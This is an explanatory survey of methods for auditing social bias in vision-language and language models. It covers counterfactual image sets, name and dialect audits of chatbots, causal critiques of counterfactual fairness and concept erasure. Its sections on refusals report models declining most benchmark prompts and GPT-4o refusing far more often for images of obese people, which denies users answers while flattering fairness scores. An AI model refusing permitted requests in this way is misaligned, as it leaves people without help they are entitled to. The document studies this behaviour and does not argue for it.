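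That figure applies only to race and gender. For sets that varied physical characteristics and race, the filter required CLIP to recognise the intended race in at least 13 of the 30 images, and the intended physical characteristic in at least 8. The figure also measures only whether each image matches its caption, not whether everything else stayed the same. For "football player", for example, the generator drew American football when the person was White, Black or Latino, and soccer when the person was Indian, Asian or Middle Eastern. When the caption described a barber, it sometimes gave the intended race to the customer instead. Howard and colleagues dropped religion because the generator mostly depicted different religions by changing the person's race.

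### Measuring skew in search results

The first use of these images was to test matching models such as CLIP. Howard and colleagues gave each model a caption with no attributes, such as "a construction worker", and had it rank all their images of construction workers. They then looked at the top $K$ images, where $K$ is the number of groups (12 for race and gender). If $p_g$ is the share of these images that show group $g$, and $d_g$ is the share it should have, then

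$$\mathrm{Skew}_g@K = \ln\frac{p_g}{d_g}, \qquad \mathrm{MaxSkew}@K = \max_g\, \mathrm{Skew}_g@K$$

Suppose the top 12 images for "a doctor" show four Indian men, three White men and one person from each of five other groups. Each group should have a share of 1/12. The skew is $\ln 4 = 1.39$ for Indian men, $\ln 3 = 1.10$ for White men and 0 for the groups that appear once, so MaxSkew is 1.39. A perfectly even result scores 0, and a top 12 with only one group scores $\ln 12 = 2.48$.

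Howard and colleagues tested six models and reported substantial skew in all of them. For "doctor", four models retrieved mostly men. OpenCLIP favoured Asian men, and SLIP, LaCLIP and ALIP favoured Indian men. CLIP retrieved slightly more women than men, but no Black women.

Some of this skew could be chance. If a model ignored race and gender completely, its top 12 would be like a random draw from a large pool with equal numbers from each group. In such a draw, some group usually appears two or three times, and the average MaxSkew is about 1.02. On the occupations that Howard and colleagues set aside for testing, the average MaxSkew for race and gender was 1.02 for CLIP, 0.98 for FLAVA and 1.40 for ALIP, so only ALIP is clearly above this benchmark. The benchmark may be too high, since images from the same set share a scene and could rank close together, which would make a top 12 with one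 image per group more likely. Still, the averages alone are weak evidence of bias in CLIP and FLAVA. The absence of Black women from CLIP's results for doctors is also weak evidence, because a random draw of 12 would miss any given group about 35% of the time.

CLIP's score may also make it look fairer than it is, because CLIP was used to filter the images. If CLIP gave a low similarity score to an image of a Black woman and the caption "a Black female doctor", the filter would have removed the whole set. This might have deleted some of the cases in which CLIP is most biased. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may introduce bias from CLIP, but argue that the effect is small because retraining on the images reduced skew in other models too. Harry Cheng and colleagues later built a dataset called CMSC for the same kind of retraining.

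CLIP's MaxSkew is far higher on this dataset than the 0.27 it scored on VisoGender, an earlier collection of real photographs, but the two scores are not comparable. VisoGender covers only gender, and MaxSkew cannot exceed $\ln 2 = 0.69$ with two equally weighted groups.

### An audit with 57 million responses

Models that generate text have more ways to treat people differently than models that rank images. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) showed the same images to five open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. The five main prompts included "Describe the image in as much detail as possible" and a request for five keywords describing the person's characteristics. No prompt mentioned race, gender or body type. With three runs per image, the main prompts produced 12.8 million responses. Further prompts,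 numerical ratings and tests of possible remedies brought the total to over 57 million. The researchers also tested GPT-4o on a smaller sample.

Nobody can read 57 million responses, so they used automated measures. One was Perspective, an online service that scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity. For each counterfactual set $c$, they subtracted the lowest toxicity score from the highest:

$$\mathrm{MaxToxicity}_c = \max_{g}\, t_{c,g} - \min_{g}\, t_{c,g}$$

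Here $t_{c,g}$ is the toxicity of the response to the image of group $g$. The table gives results for the prompt that asked for five characteristics. The 90th percentile is the value that the most unequal tenth of sets exceeded.

| Model | Race-gender, mean | Race-gender, 90th percentile | Physical-gender, mean | Physical-gender, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
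| InstructBLIP | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| LLaVA-13b | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| LLaVA-7b | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

These gaps are hard to interpret on their own because the open models' wording was partly random, so two responses to the same image could also differ in toxicity. But random variation should affect all groups equally, and the most toxic responses were concentrated in certain groups. Black people make up 2 of the 12 race-gender groups, but 40–50% of the five open models' most toxic race-gender responses were about them. Obese people make up 2 of the 10 physical-gender groups, but accounted for 60–80% of the most toxic responses there.

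Perspective probably exaggerates the result for Black people somewhat. It marked a description of a Black police officer with a holstered gun as toxic, though human readers did not. On a sample of 50 responses that mentioned a Black person, its agreement with human judgments was lower than on a general sample, but still substantial.

The other measures also showed differences by body type, which an audit limited to race and gender would have missed. All the models used the fewest competence-related words when describing obese and old people. This difference appeared in the average response, so a few extreme cases cannot explain it. When asked to rate people's job performance from 1 to 10, the models mostly gave all groups similar scores but rated obese people lower.

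The researchers listed the words that each model used unusually often for one group, then had GPT-4o pick out those that could reinforce a stereotype. The lists included "rapper", "basketball" and "jail" for Black men, and "sassy" and "bossy" for Black women. For young Asian people, they included "studious" and "reserved", which sound positive but can still confine people to a role. People who checked GPT-4o's choices judged 82% of them stereotypical.

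Some of the bias seems to come from the language model inside each system. Howard and colleagues replaced the image with a sentence such as "You are looking at a picture of an obese male chef" and gave it to the corresponding text-only model. The toxicity gaps with text correlated with those with images at 0.50 to 0.77, depending on the model. Fairness instructions had mixed results. The most effective one for LLaVA-13b lowered its 90th-percentile gap for physical-gender sets by 0.21 but raised LLaVA-Gemma's by 0.08.

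GPT-4o had the smallest gaps, perhaps partly because it sometimes refused to answer. For the prompt in the table, it refused 4–6% of the time when the person was obese, about five times as often as for other physical-gender groups. A refusal keeps the toxicity score low but denies the user an answer.

### Real photographs with edited faces

All these pictures were synthetic, so the models might respond differently to real people. To check this, Howard and colleagues ran the open models on 4,934 real photographs. BakLLaVA's 90th-percentile toxicity was 0.25 for Black men and 0.22 for Black women, compared with 0.14 to 0.17 for every other group. For LLaVA-13b, though, the groups differed by no more than 0.02. The photographs also show different people in different places, so the scenes could have contributed to the differences.

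Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, built the FOCUS dataset by editing faces in real photographs. They chose eight photographs for each of six occupations: CEO, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer. They then used a Google image editor to change only the face, producing ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of five races and two genders. This gave $6 \times 8 \times 10 = 480$ images.

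On average, pixels inside the face region changed more than six times as much as those outside it. GPT-4o labelled a subset of the images, and its labels matched the intended race and gender in 97.9% of cases. This confirms that the attributes are recognisable, at least to another model, but it does not settle whether anyone can isolate race in a face. Facial expression changed in about 12% of the images despite an instruction to preserve it. The body stayed the same, so some images have a woman's face on a man's body. This mismatch did not explain the main gender gap in salary estimates, which remained when Chen and colleagues used only images in which face and body matched.

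Chen and colleagues used FOCUS in a benchmark called REFLECT, which has three tasks, and tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and DeepSeek-VL2. In the paired task, they showed each model two versions of one photograph and asked it to choose who appeared to earn more, who appeared more educated, or whom it would feel more comfortable asking for directions. They call the last question perceived safety. They asked every question in both orders and kept a comparison only if the model chose the same person both times.

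The four models with reportable results favoured men on income and women on perceived safety. Black women lost nearly all their income comparisons, while White men usually won theirs. Many income preferences were nearly absolute. When asked about income, Gemini chose the same group more than nine times out of ten in 79% of the possible group pairings, compared with only 3% for perceived safety.

These results are weaker evidence of how the models would treat people than they seem. The models were instructed to approximate how society judges people by appearance, even if those judgements reflect stereotypes. A model could follow that instruction accurately without using stereotypes in its own decisions. Forced choices also hide the size of a preference, since a model with a slight but consistent preference for one group will pick it every time.

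The other two tasks did not include that instruction. When models saw one person at a time and chose a salary bracket, they gave men higher salaries than women, and mostly gave White people higher salaries than others. Results for education were less consistent, and showed that the format of a question can reverse a model's apparent bias. GPT-5 tended to choose the man as more educated when it saw a pair, but gave women higher levels of education when it saw one person at a time.

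In the last task, models recommended an exact salary after seeing a face and reading a short biography. This task is the closest to a real decision, and the evidence of bias is weaker than in the others. When all occupations were pooled, neither GPT-5 nor Gemini showed a statistically significant effect of race or gender, although Llama showed one for race. Effects in opposite directions may have cancelled out, since Gemini's salaries varied significantly with race for cooks, nurses and teachers. The largest gaps were for CEOs.

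Chen and colleagues also compared FOCUS with VisBias, a set of uncontrolled photographs. Gemini's salary estimates for Black people departed from its overall pattern about five times as much on VisBias as on FOCUS. This suggests that backgrounds and clothing can account for a large part of an apparent racial gap, though the two datasets differ in other ways too. For education, the departure was larger on FOCUS, so confounders can also hide a gap.

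The choice of editor also affects the results. On a small set of images made with an OpenAI editor instead, GPT-5's gender gap in salary brackets had the same direction as before in every occupation compared, but Gemini's and Qwen's did so in only half. This check used two source photographs per occupation, so chance may explain some of the disagreement.

### Testing models that refuse to answer

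Chen and colleagues had to discard 19.2% of their paired comparisons, 87% of them because of refusals. They discarded 9% of the comparisons on education, 13% on income and 35% on perceived safety. Refusals on the safety question also varied by race, so the remaining comparisons were not a random sample. They might have lost more if the prompt hadn't described the task as an academic study.

On some other benchmarks, models refuse so often that few answers may be left to analyze. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, drew 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks that ask about the person in a picture, for example whether someone is a CEO or a secretary. They counted a response as a refusal if the model declined or gave an unusable answer such as "unsure". Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81–100% of the prompts, depending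 on the benchmark, and GPT-5 refused 49–97%. Open models often refused too. For example, InternVL3.5, with 38 billion parameters, refused 61–80%.

Refusing to guess someone's intelligence or job from a photograph is arguably right. But it leaves too few answers to compare groups, and a model that refuses may still treat people differently in ordinary use. Hirota and colleagues therefore attached a photograph as if it showed the user, with a note such as "I've attached my photo", and asked for something unrelated to it. The models wrote a short story about an imaginary person, explained a term such as "eigenvalue", or answered a multiple-choice exam question. None of the models they checked refused any of these requests.

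They reasoned that the job of an imaginary character, or the difficulty of an explanation, should not depend on the user's race or gender. To measure whether it does, they used total variation distance, which compares the observed shares with equal ones. With $n$ groups, and $P(a)$ as the share belonging to group $a$,

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\left|P(a) - \frac{1}{n}\right|, \qquad \text{bias score} = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{TVD}}{1 - 1/n}$$

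Suppose a model writes 40 stories about nurses, 30 about women and 10 about men. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so TVD is $\frac{1}{2}(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25$, and the bias score is $100 \times 0.25 / 0.5 = 50$. For stories, Hirota and colleagues averaged such scores over all the jobs, personality traits and other characteristics that appeared.

They tested 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier. In the stories, gender scores ranged from 14.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 48.0 for the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3.5. GPT-5 had the lowest race score, 16.8, and a gender score of 14.5. GPT-4o tended to write about mechanics for men and nurses for women. Scores were much lower for explanations and exams. On exam questions, GPT-5 scored just 0.5 for gender and 0.4 for race, so its accuracy hardly depended on the photograph. A low score on one task did not predict a low score on another.

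The story scores probably overstate the bias, because chance alone pushes them above zero. A job that appears in only one story always scores 100. One that appears in four stories scores 37.5 for gender on average, even if the photograph has no effect on the story. Rare jobs can therefore raise the average considerably, and the effect is stronger for race, which has seven groups here. A model could look more biased just because it produces more unusual jobs. The consistent pairing of mechanics with men and nurses with women is better evidence of bias than the scores.

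Even that pattern has two possible explanations. The model might associate female users with a preference for stories about nurses. Or it might first make the character a woman to match the user, which Hirota and colleagues accept as harmless personalisation, and then give her a job stereotypical for women. Both explanations involve a stereotype, but only the first involves one about the user's interests. Comparing jobs separately for male and female characters would help distinguish the two explanations.

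This test also uses photographs of different real people, from the FairFace collection, rather than counterfactual pairs. Hirota and colleagues matched the groups on their overall mix of other demographic attributes, such as age, and the close framing leaves little background. But differences in expression, clothing or image quality could still affect the results.

### Quantity, realism and control

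Each of these three collections lacks at least one of scale, realism and tight control, and no current method provides all of them.

| | SocialCounterfactuals | FOCUS | FairFace, as used for the stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Generated images | Real photographs with edited faces | Unedited photographs |
| Size | 170,832 images in 13,824 sets | 480 images from 48 photographs | 500 photographs per group |
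| Held constant | Most of the scene, with some lapses | Nearly everything outside the face | Only the mix of other demographic attributes |

Large image collections are most useful for detecting rare events. If a model insults one person in 10,000, a test with 480 images will probably miss it. But most images in a large collection go unexamined, so errors such as the two kinds of football can remain. People can inspect all 480 images in FOCUS, but its results for nurses come from only eight photographs, so one unusual picture could influence them. An auditor could use both methods by searching for gaps in the generated images and then testing the largest gaps on edited photographs of the same occupations.

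## When is a changed name, record or face a valid counterfactual?

Most of the tests described so far change a name, a pronoun or a face and leave everything else the same. They measure how a model reacts to that cue. This can differ from how the model would have treated Laura, the applicant in the hiring example, if she had been a man, because she might then have had a different résumé. Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, concerns how the model would have treated the same person, so testing it requires a causal model of what gender affects.

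### Two ways to make Laura a man

A small causal model for the hiring example could have these links:

- Gender affects a person's first name.
- Gender affects work history, for instance because women more often take time off to care for children.
- The name and the work history both affect the text of the résumé.
- The text of the résumé determines the decision.

Gender can therefore affect the decision through the name or the work history. Flipping only the label changes Laura's name but keeps her history. Propagating the change also replaces her history with the one she would have had as a man.

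Suppose Laura has six years of experience but would have seven if she were a man, because she lost a year of work to childcare. Let $E$ be years of experience, and let $A$ be 1 for a woman's name and 0 for a man's. One hypothetical model scores résumés as $43 + 5E - 5A$. Another does not use the name and scores them as $38 + 5E$.

| | Laura as she is | Only the name changed | Change propagated |
|---|---|---|---|
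| Model that uses the name | 68 | 73 | 78 |
| Model that ignores the name | 68 | 68 | 73 |

With the cut-off at 70, neither model gives Laura an interview. A name swap reveals a problem with the first model but not with the second, even though the second would have interviewed her had she been a man. Whether that makes the second model unfair depends on whether employers may reward experience that women have had less chance to gain. The causal model separates the two effects but can't settle that question. The propagated score of 73 also depends on the assumption about the lost year. If Laura would have taken the year off anyway, to travel, the score is 68.

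### Is gender a separable feature?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that causal graphs like this one misdescribe what sex and race are. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants got in but only 35% of women. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. In the usual causal analysis, researchers draw one arrow from sex to admission and another from sex to choice of department. They then ask how admissions would change if applicants' sex changed but their choice of department did not.

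This analysis assumes modularity, meaning that one causal link can change while the others stay intact. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that some supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category. They draw an analogy with Catholicism. If a graph has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass", modularity implies that all Catholics could attend synagogue on Saturdays instead without changing what being Catholic means or its other effects. But the Mass is part of what makes Catholicism what it is. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what being a man or a woman means in our society. If that association disappeared, the category would change, and the other arrows might no longer hold.

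They also think the graph leaves out why sex discrimination matters. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is acting irrationally, but earlobes make no difference elsewhere. Rejecting women is a different kind of wrong because being a woman already affects how people are treated in many other settings. Isolating a "direct effect of sex" from that treatment would make it more like an effect of earlobes.

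Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from theories of race. They consider the claim that Nora would not have been denied admission had she not been Latina. If races do not exist, as some philosophers hold, there is nothing to change. If race is a social position created by history and power, it is hard to see how it could change while the rest of Nora's life stayed the same. Only a biological view treats race as a trait that can be changed on its own, and they reject that view as scientifically outdated. They add that people can disagree about which imaginary world where Nora is not Latina is most similar to ours, so the claim may be true on one choice and false on another.

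Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and replied that an experimenter can change how others perceive someone's race, even if nobody can change the race itself. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that there is no agreed account of what people perceive when they perceive race.

The reply seems to succeed for the narrower question of how a model reacts to a cue. Replacing "Laura" with "Daniel" is a well-defined change to a text, and if the score changes, the model has reacted to that edit, whichever theory of gender is right. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann concede something close to this when they accept that one could easily tell a decision-maker that a candidate is a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility, and watch what happens. The objection applies when a researcher calls the result an effect of gender or race, because that claim requires evidence about what the name conveyed to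 the model.

The reply doesn't help with the propagated counterfactual, which concerns Laura's life as well as how others see her. Here the objection is partly right, though it is strongest against imagined changes to a whole society. If Laura alone had been a man, mathematics would still be male-dominated and gender would mean what it means now, so one can sensibly ask whether she would have lost that year of work. But gender would have influenced her schooling, friendships and ambitions from birth, so many different lives are compatible with the change. A causal model selects one of them, and its results hold only if that selection is reasonable.

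The objection also means that a name swap can detect discrimination, but finding none does not show that a system treats women fairly. The swap keeps the work history fixed, which treats any earlier disadvantage as a neutral fact about the applicant.

### What else a name conveys

A name rarely signals just one attribute. In Chile, "María Quispe" suggests both an ethnicity and a social status (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Third-Person Audits*). *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) asked six models to fill a gap in a sentence with one of two first names, and collected 300,000 responses. The models preferred names that were older, more popular, White and less stereotypically male. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race. If a researcher replaces a common White-associated name with a rarer Black-associated one,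 a preference for common names could therefore look like a racial preference.

Researchers can match names on age and popularity, and use many names per group so that no single name has much effect on the result. Neither step removes a difference in social class between the groups if most of the names in each group convey it. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend accepting this and interpreting the result as a response to everything the name conveys. That makes sense for finding out how people with such names fare, since their names convey the same things in real life. It is less useful to a court deciding whether race was the cause. Edited faces have a similar problem, because changing a person's race in an image may also change their expression or apparent age.

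### A name audit of ChatGPT

Researchers at OpenAI tested names on a much larger scale. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, studied fairness towards the person using the chatbot, where a résumé audit studies fairness towards the person the model is assessing. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and at the time it had access to one in about 15% of chats. The audit worked as follows:

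1. The researchers collected 1.1 million English prompts from paying ChatGPT users, each the first message of a chat. A language model sorted prompts into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or giving career advice.
2. They generated new responses to the same prompts with different user names, drawn from 350 names associated with a gender or with a combination of gender and race.
3. GPT-4o compared pairs of responses without knowing which group had received which. It judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round.
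4. The researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of actual ones.

The subtraction is necessary because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a user asks for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT picks each meaning half the time for everyone, a quarter of the pairs will give the woman education and the man engineering, purely by chance. Another quarter will do the reverse. With $h_F$ and $h_R$ as the rates of stereotypes and reversed stereotypes for a prompt $x$, the bias score is the average difference over prompts:

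$$H = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_F(x) - h_R(x)\right]$$

In the example, this is $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$. If women got education 60% of the time and men 40%, it would be $0.36 - 0.16 = 0.20$.

On random chats, the gender score was below 0.1% for the five newer models tested, which included GPT-4o and o1-preview. Scores were higher on open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5-turbo scored above 2% on stories, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Response quality, including accuracy, did not differ significantly by gender or race. Four models tested before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers, had scores roughly 3 to 12 times higher than their finished versions.

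A low average rate can still matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users. At 0.05%, for example, a million chats would include a net 500 stereotyped differences. No user could notice them, because each sees only one of the two responses.

The results for gender are more reliable than those for race. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.86 for gender, but at 0.75 for comparisons between Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. Using models from Meta or Anthropic as the judge did not substantially improve agreement with people. GPT-4o's ratings also showed small stylistic differences, such as simpler language for women's names in 52.1% of pairs, but its simplicity ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.48.

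Scores were about twice as high when the name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in a user profile. The profile came with a warning that it was irrelevant to nearly all requests, which may explain the gap.

The audit covers only English prompts, mostly American name statistics, two genders and four racial groups. Outsiders can't repeat it exactly because the chats are private. It also changes only the name, so the message is the same for "Mary" and "John". Men and women may write differently and ask about different things, and the test cannot detect bias triggered by style or topic. OpenAI has continued this kind of testing, with evaluations of first-person fairness in its safety report on GPT-5.5 and its report on GPT-5.6.

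### Different cues for the same group

Later studies have examined whether testing with names produces the same results as testing with other cues. Abeliuk and colleagues tested three models with Chilean first names and surnames in nine areas of use. The responses differed in wording, tone and content, most consistently for questions about employment. They recommend also testing writing style and explicit statements of identity.

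Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, made that comparison with 14.8 million prompts. The prompts asked for medical, legal or salary advice that should not depend on the user's race or gender. The researchers signalled race in four ways: a stored first name, a stored label such as "Black male", earlier conversations with real users from the group, or a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English. They tested GPT-5.2 and two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

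The type of cue mattered more than the race it signalled. Tonneau and colleagues measured how much each cue shifted a model's answer to every prompt, then correlated the shifts. The correlation was about 0.98 when the same type of cue signalled different races, but about 0.66 when different types signalled the same race. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues implied racial gaps in opposite directions. An audit with one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority is not necessarily right, but an auditor who tests only names would not know about the disagreement.

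Models often fail to infer race from a name. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it answered "Black" for over 99% of prompts with an explicit label, but for only 8.6% to 35.6% of those with a Black-associated name, depending on the list of names. So if a name audit finds no racial gap, the model may treat Black and White users alike, or it may not have inferred race from the names. Failed inference could also have lowered the race scores in OpenAI's study, although that study used different models. Explicit labels avoid this problem, but Abeliuk and colleagues warn that direct mentions of race can trigger safeguards that hide a model's usual behaviour.

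The 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, showed the opposite pattern. It never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in its answers than in those of the other two models. This is a problem for the reply that audits need to consider only perceived race. A model can treat speakers of a dialect differently without identifying their race, at least in its stated guesses, and the consequences for a Black user who writes in that dialect are the same as if it had.

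### Having a language model rewrite the record

None of these cues changes the facts of a person's life. Anderson and colleagues try to change those facts with Mechanistic Interpretability for Counterfactual Fairness (MICF), a framework from November 2026. They tested it on tables, not text, using TabPFN. This model shares the transformer design of language models but learns from synthetic tables, and it predicts the outcome for a new row from a set of example rows. They used a language model only to write the counterfactuals.

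One dataset describes children with a possible urinary tract infection, using seven yes-or-no features, including race, sex and how long the fever has lasted. The other, COMPAS, describes 6,172 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Anderson and colleagues made one set of counterfactuals by flipping only the race entry. For the other, they gave each row to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and asked what the row would look like if the person's race were different. They instructed the model to change only features that race could plausibly affect and to avoid stereotypes. They gave it no list of causal rules, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training.

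To check the rewritten rows, they measured a causal violation rate, the share of rows that break at least one dependency between features. They estimated these dependencies from the data with an algorithm called LiNGAM. They discarded the rows that failed, which were 127 of 398 (31.9%) for the children and 843 of 3,696 (22.8%) for the defendants. LiNGAM assumes that relationships are linear and that no unmeasured factor influences two features at once, so a row that passes the check fits the patterns in the data but may not be causally correct.

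Anderson and colleagues then measured the effect of race as the average size of the change in TabPFN's prediction. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability for row $i$ and $q_i$ the one for its counterfactual, the effect over $n$ rows is

$$\frac{|q_1 - p_1| + \dots + |q_n - p_n|}{n}$$

To reduce it, they used activation steering, which changes a model's activations along a chosen direction while the model runs. They subtracted TabPFN's activations on the counterfactual rows from those on the original rows, and added a multiple of the difference at the tenth of its twelve layers (numbering from zero). The table shows the changes in percentage points at the steering strength they selected. An asterisk marks changes in accuracy that could be due to chance.

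| Pairs used to find the direction | Tested on | Effect of race | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, label flipped | Children | −15.4 | −5.5 |
| Children, label flipped | Defendants | −8.9 | −4.3 |
| Defendants, label flipped | Defendants | +16.5 | −2.5* |
| Defendants, label flipped | Children | −12.5 | −1.0* |
| Children, rewritten | Children | −2.1 | 0 |
| Children, rewritten | Defendants | −1.8 | −2.0 |
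| Defendants, rewritten | Defendants | −4.6 | −0.6* |
| Defendants, rewritten | Children | −8.8 | 0 |

The effect of race fell in seven of the eight tests, including all four in which the direction came from the other dataset. Anderson and colleagues suggest that TabPFN may represent race in a similar way across tasks. The evidence that the chosen layer holds this representation is weak. The researchers chose that layer because switching it off reduced the effect of race the most, but only by 1.6%.

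Flipped labels mostly produced larger reductions but also lowered accuracy more. Anderson and colleagues think that flipping the label can create unrealistic rows, so the direction partly encodes how unrealistic those rows are, as well as race. That is plausible, but the rewritten sets were also smaller and had been filtered, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

They also conclude that the gains came mainly from the direct effect of race and not from effects through correlated features. Their formulas don't support this, because they separate influence by whether it passes through the chosen layer. A flipped race label and a rewritten number of past offences could both affect the prediction through that layer.

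### Where the generator gets its causal assumptions

A language model that rewrites records may introduce the stereotypes that the audit is meant to detect. Suppose the generator changes a Black defendant's race and reduces his past offences from three to one. It might have learned that police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, in which case the change corrects for unequal policing. Or it might have learned the stereotype that Black people commit more crimes. The rewritten record is the same in both cases, and the causal violation rate cannot distinguish them because LiNGAM learns its dependencies from records that unequal policing would also have influenced.

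There is some evidence that generators have such biases. Eloundou and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 invented medical cases with stereotyped patients. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured some relations between entities over others, even in rewriting tasks unrelated to social groups. An instruction to avoid stereotypes may help, but the violation rate does not measure whether the generator followed that instruction.

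A stereotyped rewrite can make a model worse as well as distort a measurement. If the generator shortens a child's fever whenever it changes the child's race, steering on those pairs could make TabPFN less sensitive to the length of a fever, which is medically relevant. The prediction would then look fairer but be less useful to the doctor. A generator can also cause a test to miss a real effect. If it doesn't change Laura's work history, the test would show no bias in the model that ignores names.

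Auditors can partly address this by trying several causal models and reporting the range of results. If Laura lost zero, one or two years of experience because she is a woman, the model that ignores names would have given her a score of 68, 73 or 78 as a man, so the decision changes under two of the three assumptions. Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend that designers also state what they take race or gender to be, whom they consulted about it, and what they kept fixed. For generated records, an auditor could list every feature that the generator changed and how often. A doctor could then judge whether a child's race plausibly affects how long a fever lasts, without needing to understand the language model.

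## How can a protected attribute be removed from a model's representations?

Rewriting data takes a separate edit for every passage, image or record, and each edit can go wrong. Concept erasure changes the model's representations instead. To erase gender, a researcher collects the model's representations of texts about men and women, then fits one transformation that stops a classifier from predicting gender from them. The same transformation applies to every new text, so nobody has to work out how each text would differ if its subject were of another gender. The method requires labelled examples and access to the model's internal states.

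Most erasure methods prevent only linear predictors from recovering an attribute, and nonlinear predictors can often still recover it, as Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) show in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Linear methods are still the best place to start, because we can prove exactly what they remove.

### Subtracting a gender direction

The approach began with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a popular embedding learned from Google News articles. Simple arithmetic on its vectors solves puzzles such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", but it also produces the analogy in their title. Their remedy has three steps:

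1. Find the gender direction. Take ten pairs such as she/he, daughter/son and Mary/John, subtract one vector from the other in each pair, and find the single direction that accounts for most of these differences. Call it $g$ and scale it to length 1.
2. Neutralise the words that should have no gender, such as "nurse". Subtract the part of each word's vector $w$ that lies along $g$, and rescale the rest to length 1:

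$$w' = \frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w-(w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

3. Equalise pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", so that they differ only along $g$. If $\nu$ is the average of the two vectors without its component along $g$, the pair becomes $\nu \pm \sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^2}\;g$. A neutralised word such as "babysit" is then equally close to both.

Words that are gendered by definition, such as "father", keep their gender component. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to identify 218 such words, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 words.

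Crowdworkers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 analogies for "she" and "he" to be stereotypical before the change, and 6% after it. The embedding had completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and after the change it gave "physician". Scores on standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed.

This kind of debiasing left other traces of gender, however. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2019 that words with a similar gender bias mostly stayed close together afterwards. For example, "nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near other words that used to be closer to "she".

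### Removing directions until a classifier fails

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, used classifiers to find the directions instead of choosing word pairs by hand. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute. Its weights form a vector $\theta$.
2. Remove the component along $\theta$ from every representation by multiplying it by $I - \theta\theta^\top/(\theta^\top\theta)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The classifier now gives every input the same score.
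3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until a classifier does no better than always guessing the larger group.

They tested INLP on GloVe, another word embedding, using 15,000 words that leaned male or female. A linear classifier could at first separate the two groups perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP and to 49.3%, about chance, after 35. Removing ten directions derived from Bolukbasi and colleagues' hand-picked word pairs instead left accuracy at 80.7%, so much of the gender information lay in directions that those pairs had missed.

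The same researchers used INLP on a task closer to hiring. They had 393,423 short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. BERT turned each biography into one vector, and a linear classifier predicted the profession from it. INLP goes between the two, so only the final classifier needs retraining. After 300 rounds, the true-positive-rate gap between men and women fell from 0.184 to 0.095. (This is the root mean square over all professions, which gives large gaps extra weight.)

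Removing gender information from a dataset as a whole does not necessarily remove it from every part. A classifier that can't predict gender across all the biographies might still predict it among nurses. This matters because the true-positive-rate gap compares men and women in the same profession. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained the classifier in each round on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

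### Why one direction can be enough

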